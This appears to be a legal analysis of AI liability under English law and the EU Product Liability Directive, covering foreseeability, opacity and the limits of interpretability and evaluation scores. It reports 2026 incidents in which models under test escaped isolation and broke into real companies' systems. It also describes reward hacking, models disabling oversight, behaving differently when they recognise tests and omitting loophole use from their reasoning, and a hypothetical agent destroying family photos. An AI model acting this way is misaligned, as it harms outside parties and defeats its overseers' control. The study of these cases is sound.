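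Failing to test can also be careless in itself. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects that professionals could be negligent if they fail to test or validate an AI's outputs. This reasoning should apply even more strongly to developers, who know their systems better. Separately, the AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. The European Commission told the journalist Soares that providers must assess and reduce these risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

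These rules reduce the advantage a developer gains by not testing, but do not remove it. If a developer finds a fault and ignores it, claimants will ask for the record of that finding. If it never tested, the claimant has to show what a reasonable test would have found, which may require access to the model and an expensive expert. A judge can view the claimant's evidence more favourably when the defendant failed to keep relevant records, but it is less clear how far this would extend to tests that nobody ran.

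If the Taskforce's phrase "insufficiently tested uses" is taken literally, a foundation model developer might benefit from testing too little. A more sensible reading is that the developer normally isn't liable when another company adopts its model for a new purpose without testing it properly. But both companies may have been able to test it, and the phrase doesn't specify which of them should have.

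Safety updates create a similar difficulty. The Taskforce thinks an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks, which seems to punish responsible behaviour. This could encourage developers to withhold updates, but A&O Shearman thinks the risks of doing so probably outweigh that incentive, because withholding an update may breach the developer's duty and makes a claim more likely.

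### The defence based on the state of knowledge

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids much of this problem. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless or could have foreseen the harm.

The manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow the defect to be discovered. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. A developer therefore gains nothing by ignoring published research or skipping a test that would have revealed the defect. A rival's secret results probably don't count, because they weren't accessible. The relevant period also includes the time the product remains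 under the manufacturer's control, for example through updates, so a developer can't always rely on what people knew at release.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the older directive, is a close parallel to the invented sources. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the defence wasn't available once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model invents sources in 0.5% of answers can't defend itself by saying that it couldn't tell which answers were affected. Courts in EU countries don't have to follow the English decision, and they would first have to decide whether a 0.5% error rate makes a model defective.

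### Models that reached real companies during tests

Several incidents in 2026 are a good test of this analysis. Between April and July, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reached systems belonging to other companies during cybersecurity evaluations. No court has ruled on foreseeability in these cases, so what follows applies the English principles to the AI companies' own accounts.

OpenAI's incident was the most serious. In July, models in an internal evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". But it also cited an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that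 tests advanced models, showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, is more damaging to a defence of unforeseeability. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent communicate through an unauthorised channel and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these observations were. The company also acknowledges that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, had been familiar for years. Soares reports another OpenAI incident in May, in which models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, an outside software service.

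If a judge described the event as "models break into Hugging Face to look for test answers", it might well have been unforeseeable. But it was foreseeable by July at the latest if the description was "models under test evade their restrictions and reach outside systems", because something similar had already happened. This broader description is closer to the approach in *Hughes*. An organisation's knowledge may be scattered among its teams, but a reasonable developer would have a way to pass on warnings such as the earlier incident.

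Earlier tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, would be weaker evidence that the Hugging Face incident was foreseeable than the observations OpenAI made in May. Fortune (2026) mentions that several models tried to disable oversight in Apollo's tests. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an expert Fortune interviewed, saw no sign that the models in the Hugging Face incident were scheming or trying to mislead their users.

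Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

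Google's disclosure followed on 18 September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May after misidentifying them as authorised targets. Google said there was no damage and that it didn't consider this misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Irregular, which reportedly ran this test too, attributed the problem to human error and unintended internet access.

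In the Anthropic and Google cases, foreseeability hardly depends on how unpredictable the models were. The testers had told the models to attack computer systems, and an engineer who knew about the open internet connection would expect them to attack whatever they could reach. The connection was the unexpected part, and it was an ordinary human mistake. Anthropic says that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests could have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A judge would not need to measure the models' autonomy to decide whether omitting those checks was careless.

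Anthropic also explains that a model is tested before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". This is a good reason to test but a poor defence, because a company that doesn't know what a model can do has reason to expect surprises, and so to contain the test more carefully.

OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. This is strong evidence that monitoring could have prevented harm, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was careless in July, because the company had since improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. A court would have to ask what the monitors available at the time would have caught. OpenAI was already using such monitoring on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

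The disclosures make it much harder to call a later incident unforeseeable. Anthropic also recreated one of its incidents in a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still "at concerning rates". The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Even so, a developer with these results would struggle to argue that it couldn't have anticipated a repeat. By late September, Mills (2026) was reporting in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

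EU product liability may be harder to apply to models that companies are still testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed by Soares, points out that under the directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A court might accept that argument for an unreleased model and never consider the state of scientific knowledge. Gori asks whether a company should only have to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it.

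## Opacity: what must be explained, to whom, and how explanation is scored

Opacity matters mostly after an accident, when an injured person has to prove what went wrong, whereas foreseeability depends on what a developer could have known beforehand. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's phrase "opacity of reasoning" doesn't specify who is trying to follow the reasoning, but the same system can be opaque to a customer, less opaque to an expert the customer hires, and less opaque still to the company that built it.

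### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and computation nobody can follow

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. First, a company or state may deliberately keep a system's workings secret. Second, the person asking may lack the technical knowledge to understand them. Third, the opacity may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful, so that even an expert with full access can't follow the computation.

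COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that anyone with statistical training could otherwise assess its reasoning. The Wisconsin Supreme Court couldn't check the method, but it let judges keep using the scores, with written warnings, as long as a score didn't determine the sentence.

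Disclosure would largely solve that problem, but it does much less for a frontier model. Anyone can download the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Rost adds that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and argues that transparency is then no longer the right remedy. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on his own ratings of six governance arrangements. His argument goes too far for lawsuits, because much of what a claimant needs, such as logs, settings and earlier complaints, is ordinary information that a company can hand over.

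Wood and Rebera divide the third kind of opacity into two. A system is opaque *in practice* if a competent person could follow each step but there are far too many steps, or if the developer replaces the model before anyone can finish studying it. It is opaque *in principle* if nobody is in a position to understand it, for example because nobody can identify what its internal layers mean. They consider nearly all large machine-learning systems opaque in both ways. With better tools, though, some of what is opaque in principle today may become opaque only in practice.

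### The presumption in the Product Liability Directive

The clearest legal trigger for opacity is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants don't have to show carelessness, but it can still be hard to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

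The directive first gives the claimant a way to get more evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by limiting who reads the documents or attends the hearings. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

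According to recital 42, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. That probably covers a readable timeline made from server logs, but not a new study of the model's internal computations, because that evidence doesn't exist until someone runs the experiment.

Article 10 then allows a court to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

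| What the court must first find | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
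| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one, in Article 10(4), contains the opacity trigger. It applies if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity" and also shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Showing only that the product is a black box is therefore not enough to establish the presumption.

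Recital 48 lists factors that make a case complex: the product, the technology (for example, machine learning), the data the claimant would have to analyse, and the causal link. A causal link can be complex because proving it would require the claimant to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant must argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it or explain which features of the system cause them.

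So a claimant doesn't need an opacity score. A defendant can contest the claimant's difficulties, though, and might offer a score to do so. For example, a developer might argue that its researchers can explain most of the model's outputs. Article 10(4) is about the claimant's difficulties, so this argument matters only if the explanations reach the claimant in a usable form.

"Likely" is harder to define. The European Parliament and Council wanted to relax the usual standard of proof, which they describe as often requiring a high degree of probability. If the evidence makes a defect 60% probable, a German judge would ordinarily reject the claim, because German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true. The presumption could therefore decide the case. An Irish judge decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities and would accept 60% anyway, so the presumption may add little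 in Ireland unless "likely" can mean less than 50%.

Opacity may also decrease from one claimant to the next. Under Recital 30, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. Copies of one model version are more alike than physical products from the same series, so the first successful claimant may spare later ones most of the work of proving a defect. Developers would probably reply that the same model behaves differently with different tools and instructions.

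The presumption doesn't help with many of the harms that people associate with opaque AI. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. The presumption therefore wouldn't help the rejected job applicant in the European Commission's 2020 white paper, or a customer whose AI agent lost their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the point about financial losses in discussing JPMorgan, which leaves its agent's losses with the customer. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have filled part of the gap, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament were still arguing in October 2026 about whether to revive it, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies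 clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

### Where the presumption will apply on time

A directive needs national legislation, and many countries are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found in the summer of 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this legislation. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

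Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a software developer's guide (Januschewsky, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria still had only a ministry draft. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK need not.

Delay matters because an injured person generally can't rely on a directive itself when suing a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't always read a missing presumption into that law.

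The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive originally said 9 December, but Reed Smith reports that the EU has corrected it. An older AI product can come under the new rules if an update or its own continuous learning changes it substantially. Recital 40 treats the product as newly made available when the change happens.

The trigger may also vary between countries. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although countries generally may not adopt stricter or looser rules than the directive's. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to decide when a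 software fault justifies compensation.

### A model its maker understands can still defeat a claimant

Suppose an insulin pump calculates doses with 400 lines of ordinary code, and its manufacturer understands every line. If a patient receives an overdose and the manufacturer discloses the code, logs and test results, the patient may still need a software engineer and a diabetes specialist to find out whether two rules interacted badly. A court could reasonably find these difficulties excessive, and recital 48 gives an innovative medical device as an example of a complex product.

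A robot lawnmower might be controlled by a neural network that nobody understands. If it leaves the lawn and runs over a visitor's foot, and a doorbell camera records everything, the visitor doesn't need to explain the network, because the malfunction is obvious. Only the pump's user needs the presumption for opacity, even though a test of how well researchers understand each product would rate the mower opaque and the pump transparent.

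The difficulty also depends on the claimant's resources. A consumer association with its own engineers may manage a case that a single customer can't. It is less clear whether expense alone can make proof difficult enough. If a customer has lost €2,000 and an expert would cost €30,000, proof is possible but isn't worth the money. The words "in particular" suggest that complexity isn't the only source of difficulty that counts, but the directive doesn't mention cost in this context.

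### How researchers score explanations of a model's internals

Most research on opacity concerns the computation that nobody can follow. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity. At each step, this activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder converts the list into a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from them. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

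A standard score is the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt numbers / total variance of the original numbers)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported explaining at least 65% of the variance in the activations of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that the squared error was at most 35% of the total variance. Out of as many as 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers forced it to be very active, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

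The missing third may matter more than its size suggests, so 65% may not mean that we understand about two-thirds of the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a sparse autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

The features may also be wrong even when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

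Reliability is another problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting point, and found that in one large example only 30% of the features matched. If two experts could produce mostly different lists of concepts from the same model, a court would need a reason to believe either list.

Attribution graphs trace how features affect one another on the way to an output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable network, run one prompt, and draw the strongest connections between the active features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California,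 the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

Anthropic estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Its researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so the figure is closer to an impression than a benchmark score. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, but an agent may read hundreds of pages before it does something harmful.

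The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), gives researchers a common way to compare such methods. Its first part tests whether a method can find the "circuit", the parts of the model that do a particular task. Testers leave the circuit working, replace the activity everywhere else with activity from a different prompt, and calculate:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with nothing left working) / (whole model's score − score with nothing left working)

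If the whole model scores 10, the circuit scores 8, and the model with every component disabled scores 2, then faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 75%. The benchmark repeats this calculation for circuits of different sizes, because a circuit that includes nearly the whole model explains very little.

The second part tests whether a method can locate a specific quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition. Testers copy that quantity from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as it should. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons. Researchers had trained the best method using the quantity they were looking for, so it is of little help to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

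The benchmark has four kinds of task, including simple arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The largest model it uses has 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method could explain a frontier agent's decision.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

A claimant might hope to find the explanation in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They usually can't observe what influenced the answer directly, so they test faithfulness by introducing a known influence.

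In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. After they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

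The models did worse in another experiment, where the researchers trained them on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the loophole on nearly every question, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 newer open-weight reasoning models and found that they admitted using a hint at rates from about 40% to 90%, depending on the model. The rate also depends on how researchers define admitting a hint. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young applied three classifiers to the same answers and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%, so the choice of classifier would determine whether the same models passed a legal cut-off of 75%.

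Even a perfect score would show only that a model mentions hints planted in multiple-choice questions, and a real accident seldom has such a clear, single influence. Failure to mention a hint is good evidence that the reasoning is incomplete, but mentioning it doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is accurate. Several developers also show users only a summary of the reasoning.

### How much companies disclose

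The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Researchers, mostly from Stanford and other US universities, check each developer against 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, on matters such as training data, computing, risks and how people use the model.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. The 2025 index used some different indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the drop doesn't mean that every company disclosed less. Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

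These scores are easier to check than the others because they rest on public documents. However, a company could score 100 even if nobody understands its network. The index also rates general disclosures, but an injured person usually needs the records of one event. A company with a low score might have excellent logs and produce them under a court order.

### Why did the agent delete the photographs?

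Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to free up space on her home computer by removing duplicate files. The agent permanently deletes a folder called "old_backup", which held the only copies of 15 years of family photographs. She wants to know why and sues the developer under the directive.

The directive covers this kind of loss because she didn't use the photographs for work. A professional photographer would have no claim under it for the same folder. She can claim the cost of recovering the files, but compensation for distress depends on national law.

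| Evidence | What it could establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Her instruction, the files the agent read, the command it issued, whether she approved it | High, if the logs are complete and nobody has altered them |
| The agent's written reasoning or later explanation | A possible reason to investigate | Low by itself |
| Reruns with one input changed | Whether that input affected the chance of deletion | High for a large effect, if the conditions match |
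| Internal methods | Which internal features contributed to the deletion | Low to moderate; higher if changing the features changes the result |

The logs come first because they can rule out other causes. The developer may argue that the claimant deleted the folder herself or that a faulty synchronisation program did. A log showing the agent's command and the time would settle this, although it wouldn't explain why the agent issued the command. If the law required the product to keep such logs and the product couldn't, the court would presume a defect. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but a program that tidies up files probably isn't one.

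Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning that the folder "looks like an old copy". An expert can test whether the folder's name affects how often the agent deletes it by restoring the same files in an isolated environment and running the agent 100 times with the original name and 100 times with the name "family_photos". If the agent deletes the folder in 40 runs with the original name and in 2 with the new one, the difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 48.

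On these figures, only about 2 of every 40 deletions would have happened whatever the folder was called. The name therefore made the difference in about 95% of them:

(0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 0.95

With only 100 runs, the true rate for the second name could be as high as about 7%, but that would still leave more than 80%. This is strong evidence that the agent treated a folder's name as a reason to destroy its contents without checking for another copy. A judge can understand this explanation without knowing anything about neural networks.

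The reliability of the reruns depends on how closely the expert can reconstruct the original run. That requires the same model version, scaffold, settings and files, some of which the developer may have changed or retired. Changing one input at a time can also miss a combination, such as a folder name that matters only when the disk is nearly full. If the agent rarely deleted the folder, the expert would need far more runs.

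A study of the model's internals could add evidence if the developer agreed to it or the court could order it. Researchers might find a feature for redundant copies that was active just before the command, suppress it, and see whether the deletions stopped, which would support the explanation from the reruns. Finding nothing would prove very little, because attribution graphs often fail even on short prompts. An independent expert generally couldn't do this work on a closed model without access to its weights.

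The woman may not need any of this to win. She asked the agent to remove duplicates and it destroyed the only copies, which a court might well call an obvious malfunction. The developer cannot escape liability by saying that nobody understands why the agent did it, because under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Her question about the agent's reasons would matter more if her instruction had been vague, such as "delete anything I don't need", because the court would then have to decide whether the agent misread the files or followed a careless request.

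### Whether any of these scores measures opacity

None of them measures opacity in the sense that matters for Article 10(4).

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | How closely one tool rebuilds a model's activity |
| Share of prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | How often one team was satisfied with its own method |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | How well methods find known kinds of structure in small models |
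| Rate of admitting hints | How often written reasoning mentions one planted influence |
| Transparency Index | How much a company has published |

The first three can improve without any change in the model if someone invents a better tool. A poor result may mean that the model is hard to understand or that the tool is bad, and the score alone doesn't show which. A good result obtained by the developer's own researchers also doesn't show that a claimant could do the same.

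A better measure would test how well people can trace a system's faults. Evaluators could plant known faults, give investigators the evidence that a court would normally order a company to disclose, and count the faults they trace within a fixed time and budget. The results would show how opaque the system was to that kind of investigator with that evidence.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One model and four teams are too few for a reliable score, but the experiment shows that success can depend heavily on access, and most claimants would start with only the access the fourth team had.

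Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended the idea in *AuditBench* (2026) to 56 models with planted behaviours, using an AI agent as the investigator. Some tools that did well in isolated tests didn't help the agent find the hidden behaviour. A developer might cite a tool's benchmark score to argue that a claimant could have proved the case, but it would also need to show that investigators succeed when they use the tool. The court would still have to consider whether the claimant could afford such an investigator and had received the same evidence as the investigators who succeeded.

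## When a sound test result does not settle the legal question

A judge or regulator might be unable to rely on a test of autonomy, unpredictability or opacity even if evaluators agreed that the test was good and two independent teams got the same score. The testers may have examined a different system from the one in dispute, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Even if neither happened, people outside the company that developed the model may be unable to check the work.

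### The tested model and the system in use

Most legal rules apply to a product or system that somebody uses. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes the law's rules as concerning specific uses of AI, and product liability concerns the product that injured someone. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is an exception because it regulates the model itself.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) show in *SWE-agent* how much the system around a model can matter. They gave one model, GPT-4 Turbo, the same 300 software repair tasks with different tools.

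| What the model had to work with | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Relevant files in a single prompt, no tools | 2.7% |
| An ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent, with special commands to search, read and edit files | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent, showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time | 12.7% |

The model solved nearly seven times as many tasks in the best arrangement as in the worst. Even the number of lines on the screen changed the score by more than five points. The effect is probably smaller for current models, since strong models do well with the same group's later agent, which has about 100 lines of code and offers little beyond a command line. But tools also determine what a model can affect, however skilled it is. In some of the 2026 security incidents, an internet connection that the testers didn't know about turned a simulated attack into a real one.

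A model's provider can't test every system that its customers might build. Ten optional tools give 2^10, or 1,024, possible tool sets, before anyone changes the instructions or permissions. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, calls for providers to test a model with scaffolding and tools like those they expect people to use. That is sensible, but if a customer connects the model to a payment system the provider never considered, the customer's system is outside the tested range. The provider's score is still some evidence about that system, and the customer could find out how much by rerunning a sample of the provider's tasks with its own tools and comparing the results.

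### How hard the testers tried, and whether the model noticed

Scores also depend on how thoroughly testers elicit a model's abilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompting, tools and extra fine-tuning. Most improved benchmark results more than using five times the training compute would have. A team that skips these techniques can therefore get scores typical of an earlier generation of models.

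Under the Code of Practice, providers should avoid this and match the effort that potential misusers could make. That standard suits a rule about dangerous abilities, but it may be too demanding for a dispute between a software company and an ordinary customer. If an ability appears only after a month of expert work, the customer's employees probably won't trigger it by accident.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's safety report (or "system card") for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes how Apollo Research tested an early version of the model. The model's output included frequent statements that it was being tested, so Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

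Test results can be far off when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. Testers will see the shortcut in only 1% of runs (0.2 × 5%). They could correct this figure if they knew how many tests the model had recognised, but usually they know only how often it *wrote* that it was in a test. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that treats a situation as simulated may do things it would avoid in a real one.

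Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. In September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some tests. The result is a useful warning, but the method has the same weaknesses as interpretability methods in general.

When a model can recognise that it is being tested, evidence of its good behaviour is less reliable than evidence of its ability. A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But a court learns little about how a model treats customers from its good behaviour in 1,000 tests that it recognised.

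### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code of Practice separates a model's capabilities from its propensities and affordances. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) explains capabilities as what a model can do and propensities as what it is likely to do. Affordances are what the model's setting, including its interface and users, makes possible. For example, an agent might delete a customer's backups because it has the capability to write the command, a propensity to delete files without checking for other copies, and permission to delete the backups, which is an affordance. If any one of these were missing, the backups would survive.

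The Code covers each of the three legal concepts. It lists autonomy as a capability and the level of human oversight among affordances and other sources of risk, so it treats ability and independence separately. Its propensities include "lack of performance reliability", which Prandi and colleagues describe as inconsistent or unpredictable behaviour across similar inputs. It groups lack of explainability with human oversight. A benchmark that runs a model alone can test the capabilities and some propensities, but an evaluator has to examine a particular deployment to assess human oversight.

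The Code also names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. To check how well popular benchmarks cover these risks, Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The table shows selected results.

| Category | Kind | Questions |
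|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | 813 |
| Pursuing its own goals or seeking power | Propensity | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | Capability | 11 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | Capability | 0 |
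| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |

The researchers matched the last seven categories to loss of control. Together these categories contain 844 questions, or 0.4% of the collection. Even that figure overstates the coverage, because most of the 813 questions on misalignment came from philosophy exams and tested whether the model knew ethical theories, which it can know without following them.

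The large number for reliability is also misleading, because none of the benchmarks systematically tested whether a model gives the same answer the next day or after a small change to the question. Many of the questions were ordinary exam questions, which measure how often a model is wrong but not how much its answers vary.

The study's labels are less certain for the rare categories than for the common ones. The language model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). But if only five questions in nearly 195,000 concern autonomy, the sample probably contained none of them. The percentages also depend on which questions the researchers included. They counted 115,700 from MMLU, but the MMLU test itself has only about 14,000, so most of the rest must be training material.

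The choice of benchmarks matters more. All six are question-and-answer tests, and the researchers left out coding benchmarks. A multiple-choice question can't show whether an agent would copy itself to another computer. Specialised tests for such behaviour already existed. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (April 2025) tests skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power. SHADE-Arena (June 2025), which Anthropic helped to develop, tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing.

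Evaluators have since filled some of the other gaps. METR added open-ended tasks relevant to AI research in November 2026, and Humanity's First Exam and Rabanser and colleagues' tests measure consistency under repetition and small changes. The European Commission has included agent evaluation in a tender. The 2025 finding still means that a developer can publish excellent results on well-known benchmarks while providing almost no evidence about the risk of loss of control, but it no longer means that tests for that risk are missing.

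### What the Commission has asked for

Checking a developer's scores from outside may require access to the model, which the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand since 2 August 2026. The office can also demand documents, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

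The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", and it has moved gradually. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

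Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Many of the other requests concerned copyright.

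The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in November that the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

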